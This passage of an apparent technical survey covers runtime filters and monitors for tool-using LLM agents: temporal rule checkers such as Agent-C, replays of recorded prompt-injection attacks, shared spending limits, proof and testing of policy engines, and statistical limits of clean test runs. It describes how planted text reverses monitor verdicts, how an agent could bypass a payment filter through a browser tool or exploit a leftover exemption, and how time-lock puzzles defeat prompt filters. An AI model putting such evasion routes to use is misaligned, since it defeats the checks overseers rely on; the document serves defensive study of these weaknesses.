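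The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed does not qualify. An agent could always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so a filter that held the agent's actions until all files were closed would hold them forever.

The main practical limit of editing is that the filter must imitate an action's effects until it decides whether to allow the action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, then wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to really send it. A payment raises the same problem if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number for its next step. Editing suits actions such as file changes, which the filter can imitate in a private copy.

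### Rules that no single trace can break

A filter can't enforce some rules about information by blocking or editing actions. Suppose an assistant may read the salary list and arrange meetings with outsiders, but outsiders must learn nothing about salaries. The assistant proposes a meeting at ten o'clock. If it would have chosen ten whatever the list contained, the invitation reveals nothing. If it chooses ten when the director earns more than £100,000 and eleven otherwise, the invitation reveals something about the director's pay to anyone who knows the code. The trace is the same in both cases, even though only the second breaks the rule.

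Schneider points out that, for information flow in general, whether one quantity reveals another in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties because they apply to sets of traces.

A filter can avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter rule that applies to single traces, such as no contact with outsiders after reading the list. This rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless invitations.

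A tester can do more than the filter because it can run the same proposer twice in a simulator. The tester changes the salary list between the runs, keeps everything else the same, including any random numbers, and compares what reaches the outsiders. If the invitations differ, the two traces together are a counterexample, even though nothing looks wrong in either one alone. The search must look for pairs of runs, so each trial takes twice as much computation.

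### Checking the order of tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduced Agent-C in December 2025, a trace-keeping filter that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. A "before" rule requires the agent to have called one tool before it calls another. An "after" rule requires the agent to call a second tool at some point after it calls the first. Both kinds of rule can include conditions that link the two calls.

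In the tests with an online shop, the agent may look up an order only if an earlier call successfully identified the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Without the ownership condition, a customer could identify himself correctly and then ask about somebody else's order, and the two calls together would breach that person's privacy.

Agent-C checks each proposed call with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. It adds the call to the recorded trace and translates the trace and the rules into a formula whose unknowns are the future calls. If the solver finds a continuation that satisfies every rule, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to propose something else. A call that breaks a "before" rule always fails this test, because later calls can't change what happened before it.

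The test is weaker for "after" rules because it checks only whether the agent could still comply. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because it could close the file later. If the agent then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session and marks it as an error, but the file stays open. The guarantee covers only sessions that end without this mark. An "after" rule also can't refer to the result of the later call, so even a failed attempt to close the file satisfies the rule.

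The solver has two minutes for each check, and Agent-C discards the call if no answer arrives in time. Discarding the call is the safer choice, but a slow computer could reject a call that a fast one would accept, so the filter is not strictly deterministic.

The researchers tested two 2025 frontier models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy throughout.

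| Conformance without Agent-C | 165 ordinary tasks | 34 adversarial tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 35% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 75% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, both models reached 100% on every set of tasks. They also completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks within the policy. In the shop, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5% to 80.5%, so the 100% scores didn't come from blocking everything.

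The researchers had already proved that Agent-C enforces its rules, so the 100% result mainly confirms that the program matches the proof. The figures without the filter are more informative. On ordinary tasks, both models broke the policy about one time in seven, even though it was in their instructions and nobody was trying to mislead them.

The researchers wrote 17 adversarial tasks for the shop and 17 for the airline, each with a goal that the policy forbids, and they describe no attempt to revise the tasks after seeing what Agent-C blocked. This hardly matters for the rules in the formula, since the proof covers every sequence of calls. But an adaptive search would have looked for harmful sequences that satisfy all the rules, and 34 fixed tasks are little evidence of how many such sequences exist.

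### Replaying recorded attacks

Agent-C's rules name the tools of a particular shop or airline. In October 2026, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reported how well five generic rules would do. Each requires an earlier approval before a certain type of action:

1. deleting or cancelling something;
2. switching off a protection;
3. committing money;
4. sending data out;
5. changing a setting or operating a device.

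The researchers replayed recordings from existing benchmarks through a monitor that reports every breach of the rules. They did not run any agents. The monitor flagged 347 of 483 recorded multi-step attack chains (71.8%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The benign rate is too high for a filter that blocks whatever it flags.

The two percentages come from different benchmarks, so they don't measure the rules' accuracy on any one set of tasks. A fairer comparison uses AgentDojo, which supplied the benign runs and on which the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks. Three other monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 attack chains, so the remaining errors probably lie in the rules and the recordings rather than in the monitor's code.

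The rules were meant to depend on history, but the recordings contained almost none of the history they needed. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs includes an explicit approval, and only six of the 483 attack chains do. Without recorded approvals, the rule "no deletion without approval" flags every deletion. The researchers acknowledge that a simple list of forbidden action types would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because ordinary banking tasks also involve moving money.

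None of the recordings had real timestamps either, so they could not be used to test a 24-hour expiry on approvals or a sliding limit on payments.

Adding an approval field to the recordings would not have been enough, because the user in AgentDojo writes one message at the start and never replies, so nobody could approve a proposed action. The researchers also examined τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Agent-C's tests are based, where the user and the agent hold a conversation. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. To handle approvals, Agent-C's developers gave the agent a tool that only records the user's approval in the trace, but an optimizing agent might use it when nobody had approved anything.

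Where the recordings contained useful history, the researchers got better results by replacing the rule on money with one that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. In banking runs with GPT-4o, the number of benign runs flagged fell from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the models in the benchmark, the new rule cleared 75 of 700 benign runs that the old one had flagged. The new rule depends on a trustworthy record, however, and the researchers found that planted text could defeat a simple version of it.

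The researchers wrote their own logs to test rules about time. One rule allowed a device to operate at most twice in any six hours, which is the same kind of limit as the sliding total but uses a count instead of a sum. When a device operated at hours 0, 2 and 5, the monitor flagged the third operation. It passed operations spaced further apart. The test shows that existing tools can check such rules, but it doesn't measure how often agents would break them.

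A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. A cooperative agent might ask for the missing approval, but an optimizing one would probably turn to the 136 attack chains that the monitor missed. All of those chains ended in a type of action that none of the five rules covers.

### Several agents with one account

Agent-C's guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent is working. Two assistants that share an account break this assumption. If each has a filter with a correct sliding limit of £5,000, together they can spend £10,000 in a day.

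Sharing one total between the filters helps only if they check and update it one at a time. Suppose £4,200 has gone out and both assistants propose an £800 payment at the same moment. Both filters read £4,200, both accept, and the total reaches £5,800. The check and the update must be a single operation that no other filter can interrupt.

The alternative is to divide the limit, giving one assistant £3,000 and the other £2,000. Each filter can then check its own assistant's payments without tracking the other's. This causes more false blocks, because the first assistant can't pay a £3,500 bill in instalments even on a day when the second spends nothing.

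Engineers justify such divisions by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the following rule of proof:

- component M₁ guarantees *q*, assuming *p*;
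- component M₂ guarantees *p*, assuming nothing;
- therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee *q*.

Here *q* is "no more than £5,000 leaves the account in 24 hours" and *p* is "the second assistant pays no more than £2,000 in 24 hours". The first filter, with its limit of £3,000, guarantees *q* as long as *p* is true, and the second filter makes *p* true whatever the first one does.

The words "assuming nothing" prevent a circular argument. If each filter guaranteed to stay within the limit only as long as the other did, both could exceed it at once without either breaking its contract. Components can safely rely on each other if each depends only on what the other has already done. Phan and colleagues ensure this by running the components in a fixed order and delaying any feedback by one clock tick.

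### Two correct filters and a flat battery

Phan and colleagues apply the method to a small rover that visits a list of targets without a map and must never run out of power or hit an obstacle. Its planning component chooses the next destination, and its navigation component steers. Each component has its own Simplex filter and trusted backup controller.

The planning filter watches the battery. It sends the rover back to the last power station when the remaining charge falls to

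(energy used since the station) × (1 + ε) + a reserve,

where ε allows for errors in retracing the path. The reserve covers one more step forward, a turn, and the step back. The navigation filter watches for obstacles.

Suppose the rover has used 20 units of charge since leaving the station and has 25 left when the planning filter triggers its return. Retracing its path would take about 21.5 units, including the turn. But the navigation component's usual controller does not account for the remaining charge. It heads for the station, meets an obstacle and takes a long detour that needs 30 units, so the rover runs out of charge before it arrives. The planning filter switched in time for a return along the same path, and the navigation filter prevented every collision, so testing either filter alone would have found no fault.

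The remedy is to write the planning filter's assumption into the navigation component's contract. When the planning filter triggers a return, the navigation component must switch at the same moment to a trusted controller that retraces the recorded path. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and prove that it keeps the rover from running out of power. In their simulation, the rover reached the station with 0.07 units of power left out of 100. They set ε to zero because the simulated rover moved exactly as commanded, so a real one would need a larger margin.

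Contracts let a designer analyse one component at a time. Without them, the designer could use one large filter for all the components, but would have to work out the safe states for every configuration. Each component can be under either its trusted or its untrusted controller, so ten components have 1,024 possible configurations.

### Filters that delay, replace or see only part

Filters that only block actions are easy to combine. Schneider shows that several halting monitors on the same program together enforce all of their rules, because a run continues only while every monitor accepts it. This no longer holds when a filter delays or replaces actions.

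For example, one filter checks that the user approved an email within the last five minutes, and a second holds each email for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. If the approval check comes first, the email is sent after the approval has expired, even though both filters worked as intended. Putting the check after the hold would enforce the five-minute rule but block every email approved before the hold began, so the designers would also have to agree on a longer approval period. The three-aircraft failure of ACAS X was similar. The system coordinated each pair of aircraft, but the resulting advisories sent all three the same way.

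Even filters that only block can miss a violation if each has just part of the evidence. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) give an example from military medicine in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. An AI agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a note mentioning ammunition to the cargo list, and then proposes the crossing. A location filter confirms that the route is lawful for a medical flight, and a timing filter confirms that the marking is valid. A text filter detects the note but has no information about the marking or the route. A protected aircraft may not carry ammunition across the line, but only a check that combines all three findings can refuse the crossing.

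Kekatos and colleagues tested such a combined check in simulations of medical evacuation, military supply and a civil task. With any one or two of the three filters, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. With all three combined, no attack succeeded and the researchers observed no false blocks. They deliberately chose settings with rules that span several kinds of evidence, so the result shows that combining filters can be necessary, but not how often it is.

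Contracts for AI agents are less developed than those for rovers. In ContrAgent, a contract might pair the assumption that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data with the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. The filter can then report whether the environment or the agent failed, which helps a tester decide what to repair. ContrAgent also checks its contracts for conflicts. But Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents, so a developer can't yet use it to prove that a whole team of agents stays within a shared limit.

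Until such proofs exist, a tester has to run all the agents and their filters in one simulation and let the search control every proposer and the order in which they act. Two agents that make five calls each can interleave them in 252 ways, and three agents in 756,756. Most of these orderings are equivalent, because swapping two calls that touch different data changes nothing, so the search can concentrate on calls that use the same account, file or approval.

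## Errors in the rule and in the facts the filter reads

A simulation that tries every ordering of every agent's calls still reports only what its harm specification counts as harm. This matters most when the filter does exactly what its designers wrote and the company loses money anyway. Suppose a filter lets an office assistant pay an invoice only if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is at most $500. A bad payment can get through in four ways:

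- **Specification gap:** the assistant pays an approved supplier $300 for goods that never arrived. The filter enforced its rule correctly, but the rule doesn't mention delivery.
- **False input:** a fraudster has got his account onto the approved list. The rule and the code are fine, but the list is wrong.
- **Enforcement error:** the programmer made the code compare only the first eight letters of a supplier's name, so it accepts a stranger with a similar name.
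- **Bypass:** the assistant logs in to the bank's website with its browser tool and pays there. The filter checks only the payment tool.

A false input is strictly a kind of specification gap, but the repair is to protect the list, not to rewrite the rule.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a filter that tracks which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Its guarantee assumes that the specification has no gaps, no inputs are false and nothing bypasses the filter.

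### An independent judge of harm

Let R be the filter's rule and H the harm specification. A search that scores traces by R can find enforcement errors, but it can't find a fault in R itself, because every trace satisfies R if the filter enforces it without error. The specification gaps are the traces with

ρ(R, trace) ≥ 0 and ρ(H, trace) < 0,

so H has to come from somewhere other than R.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, evaluated a filter without an independent H. They had a language model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. They replayed recorded runs through the translated policies and reported how many the policies blocked. On ordinary tasks, the policies blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a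 record. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient and get confirmation before writing, each fired 416 times across all the recordings. The policies are strict, but these figures don't measure whether any of the blocked writes would have harmed a patient, and a policy that blocked every write would have scored 100%.

There are several candidates for a better judge:

| Judge | What it detects | What it misses |
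|---|---|---|
| The simulator's true state | Harm to anything in the simulation, even if the filter's record is wrong | Harm to anything the simulator leaves out |
| Account balances | Loss of money by any route | Leaks, deletions, and debts that fall due after the run |
| A second specification | Points that two authors understood differently | Mistakes that both authors made |
| Human review | Harms that nobody wrote down | Harmful traces that look ordinary, and most traces if there are many |

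The simulator's true state is usually the best starting point for judging whether an attack succeeded, provided the judge scores effects rather than attempts. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, combined with a prompt that kept repeating the user's request. The benchmark counted 43 successful attacks in 4,745 runs, or 0.9%. Of these, 33 were attempts at harmful calls that FORGE had blocked. The other ten involved only the agent's final answer, which FORGE doesn't check. Scoring by effects lowered the rate to 0.2%.

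Without the repeated prompt, the benchmark also exposed a specification gap: FORGE's policy didn't check hotel prices or ratings. The user had asked for the highest-rated hotel under a price ceiling. In three runs, the agent instead followed an attacker's instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The policy permitted the booking, so a search scored by the policy would have missed it.

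A second specification works best if a program can compare it with the first. *Cedar* (2024), which introduced the Cedar policy language, explains that policies written in it translate exactly into logic. As in Progent, a solver can therefore find any request on which two sets of policies disagree. A person can then settle each difference, which is a much better use of human review than reading thousands of ordinary traces.

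Language models can also judge traces, but their verdicts need checking. Sankar and colleagues audited 88 episodes that their judge had flagged although LeanGuard had permitted every call. Some involved specification gaps, where the formal policy left out a requirement. Others involved false inputs, where a model had generated confirmation records incorrectly. In others the judge was wrong, as when it flagged 18 roaming activations on phone lines that were in fact abroad.

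An optimizer will exploit a weak judge as readily as a weak filter. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless traces as harmful. Even if the filter has no gaps, 100,000 random trials will produce about 100 false counterexamples. A search guided by the judge's score will probably produce more, just as AlphaEvolve found polygons that satisfied only the checker. False counterexamples waste time, but a person can replay and discard them.

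Harms that the judge misses are more dangerous. If it doesn't detect leaks through calendar invitations, a trace with such a leak scores the same as a harmless one, so the score doesn't guide the search toward such leaks. Developers who repair the filter until the judge finds nothing will be left with the gaps that the judge can't detect. For this reason, it is worth keeping one judge out of both the search and the repairs, and using it only to check the finished filter.

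### When the proposer can write the record

A filter that relies on history fails if the proposer, or an outsider whose text the proposer reads, can write that history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured this failure for its rule on payments to new payees and a similar rule on emails to people outside the user's directory. One line of planted text reversed the verdict on 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs.

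The repair tied each fact to its source, so a payee counted as known only if a lookup the agent had made returned the name. The planted text then reversed no verdicts. On recordings without planted text, the weak and repaired versions had the same detection and false-alarm rates, so a test with no adversary would not have shown any benefit from the repair.

The repair doesn't help if an attacker can forge a lookup or has taken over the tool that answers it. The researchers also propose trusting only contacts that existed before the session began. This would stop an agent from adding a stranger to the address book and then looking them up, but the recordings lacked the information needed to test it.

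An agent can also change the relevant facts without forging anything. Suppose a user asks for the largest file to be deleted. FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and permits its deletion. If the agent then lists the files again, a different file is now the largest, and the same rule would let the agent delete it too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that refuses a deletion if any listing in the session shows a different file as the largest.

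LeanGuard takes facts such as an order's status directly from the company's database, and never treats text in a tool's output as evidence. It ties each confirmation to one action, its exact arguments and the current state of the data, and accepts each one only once. Sankar and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation record. In the experiments, a separate language model did this step and produced the incorrect records found in the audit.

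### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

In some physical systems, a filter needs at least 2*q* + 1 gauges measuring the same quantity to tolerate *q* false ones. Suppose a water tank has two gauges, one of which an attacker controls, and they read 60 and 98 litres. Either could be false, so a filter that shuts the valve may stop the flow unnecessarily, and a filter that leaves it open may let the tank overflow. A third gauge solves the problem, because the two accurate gauges agree.

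Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a general version for Simplex-style monitors. The system's state *x* changes according to a linear equation, and the monitor receives

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *C* describes what the sensors measure and *a*ₜ is the attacker's change, which can affect up to *q* measurement channels by any amount. The attacker can also influence the untrusted controller. A system is 2*q*-sparse observable if, after the removal of any 2*q* channels, the remaining measurements over time still determine the whole state.

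The theorem concerns a monitor that switches control to the backup only after the state has left a chosen region. Such a monitor can keep the system safe against every attack on *q* channels if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable. Any one gauge determines the level, so three gauges meet this condition for *q* = 1, but two don't.

The theorem assumes that measurements have no noise and that switching takes no time. The "only if" half also assumes that the controller can drive the system into the dangerous states that the false measurements would hide. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

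A second theorem weakens the requirement, because the monitor needs only the quantities that decide whether the system is safe, not the whole state. In a model of six mobile-network cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, two if it depended on a single cell, and three if it depended only on the total load. Trusted measurements made a bigger difference. With three counters that the attacker couldn't influence, the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate rose from two to six, which was all the untrusted channels.

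If a system doesn't meet the condition, the monitor can still switch to the backup whenever any state consistent with the measurements is dangerous. This preserves safety when there is no noise, but it lets the attacker force the switch at will. Similarly, an office filter could block every payment whose supporting facts are in doubt, but it would then block many legitimate payments.

Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor can't tolerate any corrupt channels if it reads only the agents' messages and compares them with models of those agents. A payment filter should therefore get the account balance from the bank, even if the agent has already reported it.

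### Rules that language models write

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into rules that code can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that for a translation to be correct, the text and the rule must agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. According to the same paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

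Language models have often mistranslated requirements into formal logic. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into temporal logic. Newer models do better, but this kind of error still matters. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that a small model, given worked examples and software that enforces the grammar, wrote valid formulas 92.8% of the time and correct ones 67.1% of the time. About a quarter of its translations would therefore pass a syntax check but enforce the wrong rule.

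Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that the models were good enough to help people draft specifications, but some plausible-looking formulas reversed an implication. Reversing the rule "whenever a payment goes out, a manager has approved it" would give "whenever a manager has approved a payment, it goes out." An unapproved payment satisfies the reversed rule, so a filter enforcing that rule would let the payment through.

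Palumbo and colleagues tried harder than most to catch such errors. Their pipeline splits a policy into numbered requirements and links each one to a rule. A model that hasn't read the original text translates each rule back into English so that it can be compared with the original. The pipeline then revises the policy until any remaining disagreements with a language-model judge, across a set of recorded runs, are labelling errors.

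They produced ten translations of an airline's policy this way, and all reached that agreement. Agents completed between 53% and 100% of their trials on three new tasks with the translated policies in force, compared with 100% with a handwritten policy.

In the five translations the team analysed in detail, seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations on one task. Some policies required a reason for every cancellation, although the airline needed one only when the customer was relying on travel insurance. Others required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation. The recorded runs contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule forbidding every cancellation would have matched all three labels.

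These errors were false blocks, which customers complain about. The same process could miss a rule that permits too much if no recorded run contained the violation. The same model served as translator and judge, so if it misread a rule the same way in both roles, there would have been no disagreement.

### What VeriGuard's proof establishes

VeriGuard's verifier proves that policy code meets a contract, but a language model writes both the code and the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again.

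A successful proof shows that the code is consistent with the contract for every input the contract covers, including rare inputs that tests might never reach. But it doesn't show that the contract matches the user's request. Suppose the user asks that no customer receive more than $100 in refunds without approval. If the model misinterprets this as a limit on each refund, and writes both the code and the contract that way, the proof will succeed even though a customer can collect ten $90 refunds without approval.

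Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's value depends on the user checking the contract by hand. VeriGuard can prompt the user to clarify ambiguities in the request. When no user is available, it uses the interpretation that seems most plausible.

The experiments provide little evidence about the proof itself. On one benchmark, VeriGuard reduced the share of successful attacks on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero, but so did a language model that judged each action. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, 63.3% compared with 40.2% under the judge. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof step, so this test couldn't show any further security gain from the proof.

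VeriGuard's results on a benchmark with its own labels are more informative. In tasks where web agents had to follow rules about which users could do what, its verdicts were correct 95.1% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. The remaining errors could come from the rules or from the arguments that a model extracts at run time, since the proof covers neither.

### Proof and differential testing in Cedar

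Enforcement errors are easier to find because the rule itself defines the right answer. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually thorough attempt to find them. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain users to perform certain actions on certain resources. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does.

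The team wrote Cedar's core twice. Customers run the Rust version. The Lean version is a model of the same program in about a tenth as many lines, and the team proved properties of it, such as that a matching "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy.

Those proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the team uses differential testing to compare it with the Lean model. A program generates random policies, data and requests, runs them through both, and reports any disagreement. Each test target runs for six hours a day, which for most targets means millions of inputs. For parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser that reads policies, the team uses property-based testing, which checks that a general property holds on random inputs. For example, a policy should be unchanged after being written out as text and read back in.

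| Technique | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Lean model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Differential testing | 10 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, unlike the model |
| Property-based testing | 11 | The parser misread some text patterns |

The octal bug matters because some programs read 010 as ten and others as eight, so a rule about one machine could apply to another.

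Testing missed the bug that made the validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. The team found it only while trying to prove that the validator always finishes. Testing also missed an error in the Rust code for "in", the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group, because no generated input had triggered it. The tests also didn't find crashes on malformed policies, because the generators produced only well-formed ones. Even a generator that reached every line of code could be weak. In a typical run, 35.5% of one generator's conditions were just "true" or "false", so the team wrote another that cut the share to 9.7%.

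Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error while it is deciding a request, so a "forbid" policy that misspells an attribute's name could forbid nothing. The validator catches such mistakes in advance if the policy's author runs it. LeanGuard would respond to such an error by rejecting the call.

Perfect code would not fix errors in the rule or in the facts the filter reads. Mondl and colleagues point out that Cedar has no memory of earlier requests. A daily spending limit therefore needs another program to supply the running total, and that total can be wrong.

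### The hardness result for text filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient external filter can work. Their main theorem, on prompt filters, uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the harmful request inside, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

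The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that there are many different innocent prompts, which the filter must let through. It shows only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived.

A related theorem covers output filters, and applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it defines harm by a measure that neither the filter nor the model can access. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine.

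A filter on tool calls is often in that easier position. It acts after the model has proposed an action, so it doesn't have to predict what a prompt will lead to. The action also has to be in a form that the tool can execute. If an office has 20 approved suppliers and pays them in whole dollars up to $500, there are 10,000 possible payments, and a tester can check every one. The choice of amount could still signal a little information to a supplier, as the choice of meeting time did in the salary example, but a payment has no field for a sealed message.

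Sequences are harder to check because five payments in a row can occur in 10²⁰ ways, too many to test individually. A running total or a proof can often solve this problem of scale, and the theorems don't show that it is insoluble.

The theorems become relevant again when a tool accepts free text or arbitrary code. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't determine what they will do. It doesn't check the agent's replies to users. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. A designer can sometimes replace free text with fixed templates. Where that isn't practical, something has to judge the text, and there is no general guarantee for a judge separate from the model.

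## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a tester runs several kinds of search against a filter, scores them with an independent judge of harm, and finds nothing. The tester might then make any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The search found no violation | A record of the methods, the budget and the harm specification |
| Violations are rare under a stated distribution of inputs | Independent samples from that distribution |
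| No violation exists | A proof, or a check of every case |

"No tool found a violation" is easy to confuse with "no violation exists." In the 2026 competition, no tool found a violation for the steam condenser, but FReaK had found violations a year earlier.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently from some distribution, runs them all, and gets no violation. Let *p* be the probability that one input drawn this way causes a violation. The probability of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

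(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 clean runs, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. If the true rate were above the limit, a test of this size would find a violation at least 95% of the time.

In the competition, random sampling found no input that broke the car's speed limit (requirement AT1) in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. With no violations in 15,000 simulations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/15,000, or 0.0002, so at most about one random input in 5,000 breaks the limit. Yet GLLMPro, using the same input format, needed only one simulation to find a violation.

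A random search that finds no violation and a targeted test that finds one can both be correct. Suppose a violation needs five throttle values that are all in the top tenth of their range. Only one random input in 100,000 qualifies, but a test that sets all five to full throttle finds a violation immediately.

The bound also requires independent runs, which are hard to get from an agent's log. In the office trial described earlier, the assistant made 10,000 proposals in a month and nobody reported any harm. If the proposals were independent, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 0.03% per proposal. But an assistant repeats itself, and one misunderstanding can affect a whole day's work. If the 30 days are independent but the proposals within each day are not, the trial shows only that harm occurs on fewer than about 9.5% of days. Both limits assume that somebody would have noticed any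 harm.

### Why the bound fails for a proposer that chooses

The rate *p* depends on the distribution as well as the filter. Suppose a programmer exempted one eight-digit account number from the payment rules during testing and forgot to remove the exemption. A million random account numbers have about a 1% chance of including it. After a million clean trials, the tester can correctly report a rate below three in a million. But an assistant that finds the number in an old test file can use it for every payment, and all the payments will get through.

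If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as it was in the test, the violation rate can rise at most tenfold, so the limit for AT1 would become 0.002. But no such factor limits an optimizing proposer, so only a violation rate of exactly zero is safe against it, and the test's upper limit of 3/*n* is always above zero.

The bound is still useful for events that nobody chooses, such as the delay before a bank update. Once a search has found a harmful sequence of payments that depends on a late update, a tester can replay the sequence with randomly drawn delays to estimate how often it works.

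A tester also can't apply 3/*n* to the individual simulations of an adaptive search, because each one depends on earlier results. If the tester repeats the whole search from independent random starts, each search can count as one trial. Ten searches that find nothing then give an upper limit of 26% on the chance that another search of the same kind would find something. This is a weak result for 15,000 simulations, and it doesn't cover other kinds of search.

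### Estimating how much of the input space is unsafe

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement and where the violations lie. The aim is to learn more from a search that finds no violations.

Part-X begins with the whole input space as one box. It simulates some inputs and fits a Gaussian process, a kind of model used in Bayesian optimisation that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. If the lower end of that margin is above zero throughout the box, Part-X labels the box satisfying. If the upper end is below zero throughout, it labels the box violating. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the process with a separate model for each half. It keeps sampling the labelled boxes, concentrating on those where the model predicts the greatest chance of a violation, and withdraws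 a label if new results contradict it.

The output is a map of the boxes and an estimate of the normalized falsification volume, which *ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst, 2022) defines as the share of the input space in which the model predicts a violation. This volume equals the chance that a uniformly random input causes a violation. It therefore measures how rare violations are and has the same weakness as 3/*n* against an optimizing proposer. The map is more useful because developers can look for faults in the violating boxes or keep the system out of them.

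Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the simulated F-16 recovery system, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. At each of several altitudes, they ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and used 250,000 random simulations for comparison.

| Starting altitude | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Part-X's upper limit, per million inputs | Lowest altitude Part-X reached |
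|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | 702 | −38.5 ft |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | 9.3 | −0.04 ft |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.06 ft |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 11.6 ft |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 ft |

At 2,300 feet, Part-X's average estimate was 687 violating inputs per million, close to the 679 from random sampling. At 2,338.4 feet, none of the 250,000 random simulations crashed, but Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs. At that rate, a team making ten runs would have a 43% chance of finding no crashes.

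The random simulations were just as clean starting at 2,400 feet as at 2,338.4, so counting clean runs can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing the margins can. The lowest altitude reached in the random simulations was 0.07 feet when they started at 2,338.4 feet and 61.7 feet when they started at 2,400. At every starting altitude in the table, the largest loss of height that Part-X found was between 2,338.3 and 2,338.5 feet. This agreement is much better evidence that 2,400 feet is safe than the number of clean runs. But this kind of evidence depends on a score that varies smoothly, which a rule about who may receive the salary list doesn't provide.

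### Bounds of zero where violations exist

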